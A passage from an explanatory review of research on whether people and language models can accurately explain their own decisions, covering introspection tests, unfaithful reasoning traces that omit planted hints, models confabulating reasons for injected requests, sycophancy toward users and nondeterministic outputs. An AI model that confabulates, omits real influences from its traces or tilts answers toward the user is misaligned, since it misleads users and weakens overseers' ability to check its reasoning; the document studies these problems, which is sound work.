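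The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different ranges of models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. The September study included several models near the bottom of the ability range.

The tests also demand different skills. Turning a favourable review into a hostile one takes some writing skill, and a good editor could reverse the model's label without knowing how the model classifies reviews. A high flip rate therefore partly reflects how well a model edits. Writing skill is less obviously relevant to whether a model mentions a hint.

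Training also differs between large and small models, and among large models. Young found that a model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. DeepSeek-R1 and the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale are similar in size, at 671 billion and 685 billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues measured an acknowledgement rate of 39% for the first and Young measured 89.9% for the second. Size can't explain that gap, though differences between the two studies may explain some of it.

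Changing the instructions can make explanations more plausible but less faithful. When models in the September study had to identify the evidence for their label before editing, their edits were smaller and closer to the words people had marked as important, but they reversed the label less often.

### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

Nisbett and Wilson argued that a stranger could explain a person's choice about as well as the person could, and the same may be true of language models. If a different model can explain an answer as well as the model that gave it, the self-explanation may still be useful, but it contains no special knowledge of how the model reached the answer.

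Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain in prediction for the three best models in each family.

| Models explained | With their own explanations | With another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
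| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, self-explanations did better than explanations from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to how they produce their answers. But the advantage is small, since a model that had no inside information and could only generate good reasons for the same answer provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

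In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. Both learned from the same records of the first model's behaviour, but the first model made better predictions. The researchers concluded that it had drawn on something internal.

The models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour appeared only for short answers. They could not usefully predict, for example, the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. The models' reasoning traces also tend to leave out these influences.

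Where the advantage does appear, it could also arise because similar models behave similarly and every model is most similar to itself. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, separated this effect from real inside knowledge. A language model gives every sentence a probability, which researchers can read directly. They compared these probabilities with the models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical. Across 21 models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from its similarity to itself.

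More recent results are mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal workings explained them better than other models did, even more capable ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned to predict how changes to a question would affect an answer, and each predicted the other's answers as well as the other model did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes tests in which a simple formula that used only the input did as well as the model's self-report.

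Some of the dispute is about how to define introspection. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They set Gemini's "temperature", which controls how random its word choice is, to a low value. Gemini correctly inferred the low setting from the consistency of its own replies. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which the model has to do better than another model reading the same text. Gemini's method gives it no obvious advantage on that test, because anyone reading the replies can see whether they are consistent.

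*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists privileged access as a hypothesis. Most of the results fit the reading in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model is somewhat better at modelling itself because the model explaining and the model being explained have the same learned concepts. This doesn't require awareness of how it reached a particular answer. People may have a larger advantage, since Morris and colleagues' participants clearly outdid the paid observers, but the measures are too different for an exact comparison.

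### Explanations of a request that nobody made

A model with good access to its own processing should notice when someone interferes with it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this by adding the internal pattern for a concept such as "bread" to a model's processing and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The models detected a moderate share of the injections. With the standard wording of the question, they never reported an injection when there was none.

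*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, November 2026) had a much worse result. Ou altered how six models internally represented the user's request without changing its text. In one case, the text asked for a haiku about a cellphone, and the alteration replaced the cellphone with a quark. The model reasoned about quarks and wrote a haiku about one. When Ou made the models repeat the request word for word, they gave the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic.

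Warnings hardly helped, and fewer than 5% of the poems were about the true topic alone even when the prompt repeated it. Some traces mentioned both topics and contained a made-up story to reconcile them, such as that the user had been confused or had corrected a mistake. In one model, these stories appeared in 8% of traces after a vague warning and in 46% after a warning that named the true topic.

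Ou compares this with Johansson and colleagues' card trick, in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The comparison is fair, but Ou also considers a less dramatic reading. The alteration may have changed what the model took its input to be, in which case the trace accurately reflects a corrupted input. This might also explain why models could detect "bread". Ou altered the request itself, but in those experiments it stayed intact, so the models could compare the foreign concept with it.

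Ordinary users are unlikely to run into this, because it requires access to a model's internals. Ou tested only fairly small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in the common practice of checking a trace by seeing whether its reasoning supports the answer. Here the reasoning fully supported the answer, and an inspector could have found the problem only by checking the user's original message.

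## Language models put through experiments designed for people

Results for people and for language models are hard to compare because psychologists and computer scientists usually set different tasks and score them differently. Morris and colleagues compared the weights people reported with the weights that fitted their choices, while Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanation helped an observer predict its next answer. A correlation of 0.80 in the first study can't be compared directly with a 35% gain in prediction in the second. Two studies have come closer to a direct comparison by giving language models a version of an experiment that psychologists designed for people.

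### Teaching a model preferences and asking what they are

A model asked how it chooses a flat could give a sensible answer just from having read about people choosing flats. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by teaching two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. (Adam Morris, who led the study of rented homes, also worked on this one.)

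The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and a random number from −100 to 100 set how much the character cared about each. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each character picked the option with the higher weighted total, the textbook method that Morris and colleagues also used.

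The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed which option the character had picked but never the weights. Afterwards, each model made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights that best fitted those choices. These estimates correlated with the characters' actual weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly.

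Finally, the researchers asked each model to imagine that it was, for example, Macbeth choosing between two condos, and to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute instead of making a choice. Each request started a new conversation, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character and compared the averages with the weights the model had actually used.

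| Correlation of reported weights with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row checks whether a model could guess the weights without the fine-tuning. The original models answered the same questions, and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights the fine-tuned models were using, so common sense can't explain the second row. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights ($0.54^2\approx0.29$). At 0.74 they account for about 55%.

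For the third row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The models could not have done better by memorising the answers, because they never saw the correct weights for the characters in each test.

This training also helped with preferences that nobody had taught the models. Plunkett and colleagues had the models make choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

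Common sense could explain much of the accuracy before training. A model that has learned that people like quiet hotels may choose the quiet hotel and report that quiet matters, even if it has no information about how it chose. The improvement with training is harder to explain this way, although some of it may come from learning to use the −100 to 100 scale more consistently.

### Whether the trained models match people

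The correlation in people was about 0.80 in the first study of rented homes by Morris and colleagues, 0.86 in the second study of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Plunkett and colleagues use the first figure when they write that their trained models are similar to the highest correlation found in people, but 0.80 is neither the highest human result nor a typical one.

The human and model figures are also different statistics. The human figure is the average of a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues calculated the model figure from all 500 attributes together (five for each of 100 characters).

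Averaging the correlations for each product can give a very different result from pooling all the attributes. Suppose a model gives three attributes of condos weights of 10, 20 and 30 but reports 60, 70 and 80. For refrigerators, it uses weights of 60, 70 and 80 but reports 10, 20 and 30. Within each product, the reported weights rise exactly in line with the real ones, so the average correlation is 1. If we pool all six attributes, the correlation is −0.81. Real data won't be as extreme, but an averaged 0.80 and a pooled 0.75 are not directly comparable.

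Morris and colleagues also ran an analysis closer to the pooled one, combining everyone's weights while allowing for differences between people and between attributes. The standardised slopes, which can be read roughly like correlations, were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. On this measure, the trained models did as well as the best human group, and even the models not trained in self-report were close to the people choosing films. It supports the claim of similar accuracy better than the measure Plunkett and colleagues quoted.

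The tasks differed in ways that could favour either side. The people had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, while the models had to report without seeing any choices. Many of the people choosing homes had only one attribute to report, while the models' random preferences usually involved several. But nobody trained the people to give accurate reports, so the fairer comparison for ordinary people is with the models' 0.54 and 0.50, not with 0.74 and 0.75.

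Human accuracy also depends on how researchers define the attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI replies with how they rated 29,347 replies. People who said a quality mattered to them favoured replies from models that others perceived as strong on that quality, but not replies that scored higher on measures of it calculated from the text. Morris and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by showing participants a table with a value for every attribute, as Plunkett and colleagues did with the models they tested. Self-knowledge was probably better in both experiments than it would be for choices about something as vague as a good reply.

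### Whether the reports depend on the choices

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Fine-tuning may have separately changed how a model chooses and given it a tendency to describe those choices correctly. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Morris and Plunkett call this "causal bypassing", because the training produces an accurate report that isn't caused by the state it describes.

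A bank could train a loan officer to refuse long loans and also give him a card that describes the policy. If a customer asked for his reasons, he would read out the card. The card would be accurate, but it wouldn't depend on what he does, so he would keep reading out the same reasons even if his habits later changed.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* credits Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but notes that stored knowledge of this kind could still explain their results. Morris and Plunkett think that experiments which inject a concept into a model's processing do rule out causal bypassing. Those experiments have a different problem, because four models often reported an injection even when *Can LLMs Introspect?* used only the wording of a prompt to push them towards a concept. The models may notice that something is unusual without knowing that anyone has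 altered their processing.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a direct connection between choices and reports. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose internals anyone can examine, and averaged the correlations for each character separately, much as Morris and colleagues had done for each person.

The models learned to choose long before they could describe their choices. Partway through training, the largest model's choices correlated with the characters' weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the correlation for choices had risen to 0.92 and the one for reports to 0.83, though the researchers never trained the model to report anything. The smaller Qwen3 models' reports never became that accurate. Two of them, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, ended up choosing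 well but giving reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth, which the researchers can't fully explain.

The 0.83 figure is the closest match to the human 0.80 and 0.86, but it is better evidence of what a model can do than of what is typical, because Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one that scored best on choices and reports together. When they repeated the search on Google's Gemma 4 models, only some runs of the larger model combined good choices with accurate reports. In every other run with good choices, the correlation for reports was 0.3 or lower. So a model's skill at a task is a poor guide to how well it can explain what it is doing.

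To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at where the largest Qwen3 model, which processes text through a stack of 64 layers, stored the preferences. They removed what each layer had learned and found that the model with accurate reports relied on layers about five or six steps earlier than the model with inaccurate ones. They suspect that the preferences have to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use them. A further experiment supports this. A medium-sized Qwen3 model could not report its weights accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

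They then trained 32 pairs of models to choose for a new character. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, they scored how much every newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The similarity, which would be 1 for identical patterns, averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

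These results count against the idea that the accurate models' reports come from a source separate from the one behind their choices. Their choices and reports draw partly on the same stored preferences, so changing those preferences should affect both. But 0.34 is far from 1, and the two groups' scores overlap so much that the method can't show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Some accurate models had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that their reports may have been right without drawing on what drove their choices.

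Researchers can't examine people in this way, so Morris and colleagues had to rely on comparing them with paid observers.

### Swapped choices in people

Morris's method tests how well people and models know what influenced their choices, while the card trick with photographs tests whether they notice when someone else misrepresents the choice itself. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried versions of the card trick on people and language models, using pairs of AI replies instead of faces. AI companies pay people to compare such pairs and use the results to train their models.

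Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of replies. They picked the better reply in each pair. On half the trials, a new page then showed them the reply they had picked and asked them to justify their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the other reply instead. The two replies no longer appeared side by side, and no label showed which was which.

The 50 participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of them missed all four of their swaps. Johansson and colleagues had found much the same for faces.

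One pair of replies explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the reply about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

That looks like a clear case of confabulation, but most of the justifications were less clear. Wu sorted all 200 by what they referred to:

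- 9% pointed out the swap.
- 21% referred to something in the reply on the page.
- 34.5% referred to something in the reply the person had originally chosen.
- 35.5% were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

So people missed 91% of the swaps, but they clearly invented reasons from the wrong reply in only 21%. In another third of cases they may have been giving their real reasons, from memory, while the wrong reply was in front of them. (Language models did the first sorting, and Wu reports checking it by hand. The boundary between the middle two groups is a matter of judgement.)

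Some participants may also have noticed more than they wrote down. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may not have cared much which reply was better. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing choices only 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### False statements about a model's choice

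Wu gave each of 15 language models 200 pairs of replies. For each pair, the model picked one reply and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Wu then counted how often the model accepted the false statement and defended the reply it had rejected.

Nine of the 15 models accepted it at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. At first sight, most models seem far better than people at identifying what they chose.

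But the models had an advantage over the people. Both replies, the model's choice and its reasons stayed in the conversation, and a language model processes the whole conversation each time it answers, so it could catch the false statement by comparing two pieces of text. The people had to rely on memory, because Wu had removed both replies from view and put the wrong one on the page. Wu could have made the tests more alike by leaving both replies and each person's written reasons on the screen.

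Wu tested how much the models relied on this record by having them give only a label, such as "A", in their first answer. Four of the 15 models then accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, and one model did better than before. The surge from near zero to over 50% mentioned in the paper's abstract is a poor description of the models as a group.

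The label was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 could have used it to correct the user. Wu concludes that some models check the user's statement against their own earlier reasoning, while others go back to the original replies. A model trained to be helpful may also simply treat a request to explain why response B is stronger as a request to make the case for B. Accepting the statement doesn't show that the model had lost track of its choice, just as a person's silence doesn't prove that they missed a swap.

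The deception also differed between the two experiments. In the human version, Wu replaced the reply people had chosen, as Johansson and colleagues had replaced the photograph. In the model version, the record stayed intact and only the user's description of it was false. A closer equivalent would be to edit the model's first answer and then ask it to explain that answer.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran et al., 2025) suggests that such an edit could have a large effect. A model tended to stick with its first answer when it could see that answer. The tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer had come from another model. It then changed its mind 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. The model stuck with an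 answer because it saw the answer presented as its own, so it would presumably also stick with an answer it had never given if that answer were presented the same way.

Removing the record would not make the test fair either. A person who can no longer see a choice may still remember it, but an ordinary language model keeps nothing from a conversation except the text. Without that text, it could only judge the two replies again, and if it picked the same one, it would look as though it had remembered its choice.

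In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but told it that the other reply was much better and that it should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models, excluding two for which a coding error spoiled this condition. The similarity to the 91% of swaps that people missed is a coincidence. The models gave way to an opinion after being told correctly what they had chosen, and Wu didn't put any people under the same pressure.

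In Wu's experiment, even a model that always identified its choice correctly could repeat reasons that had nothing to do with how it made that choice. The low acceptance rates therefore don't conflict with the evidence that models' explanations often leave out hints that changed their answers.

### Confidence on the same questions

Researchers have also compared how well people and models know when they are right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe research that gave both the same task. Both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that models have trouble adjusting their confidence based on how well they have just done, a limitation that researchers did not find in people.

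This comparison is the best matched of the three but has the least to do with explanations. Plunkett and colleagues point out that knowing whether an answer is correct is different from knowing what produced it. A loan officer may be rightly confident that a customer will repay and still be wrong about what made him think so.

| Task | People | Language models | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the weights behind one's choices (Morris and colleagues; Plunkett and colleagues) | Average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, 0.57 for films | 0.54 and 0.50 before training in self-report, 0.74 and 0.75 after | People's figures average over individuals who had just made the choices; models' figures pool all attributes |
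| The same task, averaged for each character (Atkinson and colleagues) | As above | 0.25, rising to 0.83 later in training | The researchers chose the training settings partly for accurate reports |
| Notice a false account of one's choice (Wu) | Missed 91% of swaps | Nine of 15 models accepted at most 1.5% of false statements; one reached 51.7% without its earlier reasons | Models could reread the conversation; people had only their memory |
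| Judge whether one's answer is right (Steyvers and Peters) | Overconfident | Overconfident, with similarly informative ratings | Tests knowledge of whether an answer is right, not of what produced it |

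## Whether an explanation can be reproduced and checked

The Harvard group's table lists reproducibility as a strength of AI systems, but a customer who disputes a refused loan could want the bank to reproduce several things. The bank could process the same application again to see whether it gets the same decision, ask for the explanation again and compare the reasons, or change one fact, such as her sex, to see whether the decision changes. If she sues, it may have to do all this for a decision it made years ago. Repeating the decision is easy if a fixed scoring model made it. It is harder than it looks with a language model and, strictly speaking, impossible with a loan officer.

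### Experts who judge the same case twice

A bank officer who is asked to review the same application again may remember it and just repeat what he said last time. If he has forgotten it, he has still seen hundreds of other applications since, and the bank's policy may have changed. Researchers can get closest to an exact repeat by giving experts an old case without telling them they have seen it before.

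In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 examiners each compare 25 pairs of prints that they had already judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger, and 90% of their decisions that they came from different fingers. They repeated 92% of the matches they had rated easy or of medium difficulty, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult.

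Forgetting and learning seem to explain little of this inconsistency. When examiners saw the same crime-scene print twice within days, 92.2% of their judgments about whether it was good enough to identify someone stayed the same. After seven months, 89.7% did. Most of the changed decisions were to or from "inconclusive", and Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the variation to borderline cases, where an examiner has to sort a continuous range of evidence into a few categories.

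Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, report a similar figure. When fingerprint experts unknowingly judged their own past cases again, 89% reached the same conclusions. Experts in other fields may be less consistent. *A call for open science in forensics* disputes the high consistency that one large study reported for firearm examiners, and describes the examiners' repeatability as "rather weak".

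These studies tested decisions, not reasons. *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis* comes closer to testing reasons, because it had people describe the features of breast lumps that a doctor might cite to explain a diagnosis, such as their shape and edges. It measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Readers' agreement with their own earlier descriptions was 0.77 after one month, 0.66 after two and 0.56 after three. For the boundary of the lump it was between 0.15 and 0.53, so a reader who mentions an unclear boundary today might well not mention it next month. (There were only three readings, so one unusual session could account for some of the decline.)

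In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this kind of unwanted variation "noise", as when a judge decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. Kahneman told The Conversation that noise can be identified only in a set of judgements, not in a single one. A customer who is refused a loan therefore can't find out whether the same officer would have approved it on another day.

### Why language models give different answers to the same question

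The bank's scoring model is a fixed calculation, so the same application should produce the same score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which a graphics chip performed the same large multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. A different chip or software version might change the last few digits of a score, but that would change the decision only for an applicant whose risk was almost exactly at the bank's limit.

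A language model's answers to the same prompt usually vary by design. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time, but the answers often still differ.

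The reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Such differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a point where two answers to the same question split. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the model has written a different word, everything after it can differ too.

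Yuan and colleagues suggested that the order of addition varies because parts of a chip work in parallel and finish at different times. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, since the operations a language model normally uses to produce an answer don't depend on which part finishes first. It says the order varies because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the same time.

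To measure the effect, the lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

That difference is harmless, but others change the answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or roughly three problems. Models that write long reasoning traces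 varied more than models that don't, probably because a long trace gives small errors more chances to change a word.

### The cost of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

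Yuan and colleagues instead propose keeping more digits during the calculation. In their tests, this removed nearly all the variation.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer modes that are meant to repeat answers exactly. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that these modes work for some models and not others. With a Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With a small Gemma model, both programs' modes failed some comparisons in every kind of test. The standard was strict, since it required every probability to match to the last digit, and many of the mismatches might never change a word. Qin and colleagues built a system of their own that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

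Most public services don't offer exact repetition because it slows their servers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for it could slow down all the others in its batch and cut a server's output by 56%. The slowdown is shrinking. Xin and colleagues' system, from November 2026, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the exact-repetition modes in vLLM and SGLang. Companies will soon find it hard to cite speed as a reason for not offering exact repetition.

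### Explanations that change between runs

Like LIME's explanations, a language model's self-explanations can change even when its decision doesn't. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had language models judge whether two records described the same thing and explain their answers. Even when a model gave the same answer to a reworded request, it often gave a conflicting account of what would have reversed that answer.

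Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself changes how accurately it answers. If a bank re-runs a refused application and adds "give your reasons", it is no longer repeating the original request.

All this makes fidelity harder to test. Suppose a language model refuses a certain loan application in 80% of runs. A tester changes the applicant's sex and runs each version once. Even if sex has no effect at all, the chance that the two decisions differ is

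$$2\times0.8\times0.2=32\%.$$

The tester could easily conclude that the model discriminates, and that an explanation that omitted the applicant's sex was false. Running each version 100 times solves the problem. If the model refuses about 80 times for each version, sex probably made little difference. If it refuses 80 times for one and 50 for the other, sex mattered, though nobody can say that it decided any particular run.

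Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a loan model were as unstable as the one in Xin and colleagues' maths test, about 25 decisions in 1,000 would change just because the server was busier. Some answers in the experiments with planted hints probably changed for similar reasons, and in those cases omitting the hint from the trace was correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence of fidelity.

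*Thought Branches* (2025) likewise argues that a single reasoning trace is not enough to show why a model made a decision. The researchers cut a trace at a chosen sentence, had the model write the rest many times, and compared the outcomes. Some traces contained sentences about self-preservation, which a reader would naturally take as the motive for what the model did next. The comparison showed that these sentences had little effect on the final decision.

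### Asking a copy that doesn't know

People often have to ignore something they know. For example, a recruiter who has seen an applicant's name may try to decide as if she hadn't. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether language models can do this, and then gave the models a way to find out what they would have decided without that information.

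The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and a ninth "blind" version that mentioned neither sex nor race. The models were GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model.

For each answer, the researchers calculated the log odds of a yes, $\ln(P_{\text{yes}}/P_{\text{no}})$, and measured how far it was from the value for the blind answer. A distance of 1.34 means the odds differ by a factor of about 3.8, enough to raise a model's chance of answering yes from 50% to 79%.

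| Instruction to the model | Qwen: average distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you hadn't known | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without race or gender | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blind answers, and asking what they would have decided without the information moved them furthest. The instructions did reduce the average preference for particular groups. In the scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men, but it favoured women when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's sex. Some of the extra distance may come from the added wording, since models are sensitive to small changes in a request. Even so, a model's statement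 that race made no difference to its decision is poor evidence that it made none.

Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves, which saw only what they chose to tell it. The models didn't use this option well on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. GPT-4.1 revealed the person's sex in a third of those calls by writing "he" or "she", and Qwen did so in 78%.

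So the researchers wrote the blind question themselves and gave each model the answer that a copy of the model had given to it. Both models nearly always adopted that answer. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than when they had no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group. The result is limited because the models only had to accept an answer the researchers had already obtained for them. A bank could get the same benefit by removing race and sex from the application before giving it to the model.

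The copy is more useful as a check. In a second experiment, the models judged 60 disputes between a user and someone else, and usually favoured the user. GPT-4.1 had the answer of a copy that wasn't told which side the user was on. It followed that answer 83% of the time when the answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this "knowingly" sycophantic. That is a strong word for a gap of seven percentage points, which could come from the same bias that affected the original answers. But the record shows each case in which the model overruled its copy, so an investigator can examine those cases.

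A person can't forget a fact and then judge the same case again without it. Christian and Mazor cite research in which people who had learned a fact misjudged what they would have thought without it, even when researchers warned them or paid them to get it right. An employer can hide names from a recruiter, but can't erase her memory of the files before showing them to her again with the names. Giving the censored file to a colleague is a poor substitute, because two people may judge the same file differently. Ulery and colleagues found that fingerprint examiners repeated 69% of their own difficult matches, while other examiners agreed with such matches only 55% of the time.

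Identical calls to a language model can return different results, even at temperature zero. GPT-4.1's probabilities varied considerably between such calls, so Christian and Mazor averaged 50 calls for each figure.

### Re-running a decision years later

Suppose the customer sues three years after a language model refused her loan. To repeat the decision, the bank needs:

- the exact weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training;
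- the whole prompt, including any instructions from the bank that the customer never saw;
- the settings, such as the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random choices);
- the same software and type of chip, set up in the same way;
- everything the model received while it worked, such as search results, retrieved documents and the output of other programs.

Reproducing a model's explanation requires its weights, which are often the hardest part to keep. A bank that rents a model usually has no copy of them, and once the developer retires that version, nobody outside the developer can run it. Even if the bank kept everything else, it may be able to test only a newer model, which might make different decisions for different reasons. A bank that runs a model with public weights can store its own copy.

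A bank needs to store search results and documents because they change. If the model looked up the customer's employer in 2026, the same search in 2029 may find that the company has closed. But even complete records won't cover every test. If a tester changes the customer's job, the model may search for a different employer, and the records won't contain what that search would have found in 2026.

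For many purposes the bank doesn't need an exact repeat. If 100 new runs produce 97 refusals, the tester can be fairly confident of having the right system and can start changing facts. If they produce 50 refusals, the tester learns that the customer's refusal was close to chance, which nobody could establish about a loan officer's decision.

### False explanations that repeat exactly

If Claude 3.5 Haiku were set to repeat its outputs exactly, it would explain how it added 36 and 59 in the same words every time, but the explanation would still be wrong about carrying the 1. Qin and colleagues similarly note that their definition of a deterministic system requires the same output every time, but not a correct one.

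Repeating a decision catches some human errors because people are inconsistent. Ulery and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners 226 pairs of prints that the same examiners had earlier wrongly judged to come from different fingers. They repeated the mistake only 30% of the time. A program that repeats itself exactly would make the same mistake on all 226, so a second run would catch none of them. It also wouldn't show how close a decision was. If "have" were only a hundredth of a percentage point more likely than "know", the program would still write "have" every time.

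A changing explanation is not necessarily false either. The bank refuses both long loans and applicants who are new in their jobs, so a model might attribute the same refusal to the length of the loan on Monday and to the new job on Tuesday, and be correct both times.

Changing the input and rerunning the model is a better test of a stated reason than reproducing the explanation. Suppose the bank says that the customer's short time in her job was the only reason for the refusal. If the model still refuses her in nearly every run with a longer time in the job, the explanation is wrong, however many times the bank can reproduce it.

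## How audiences and training shape explanations

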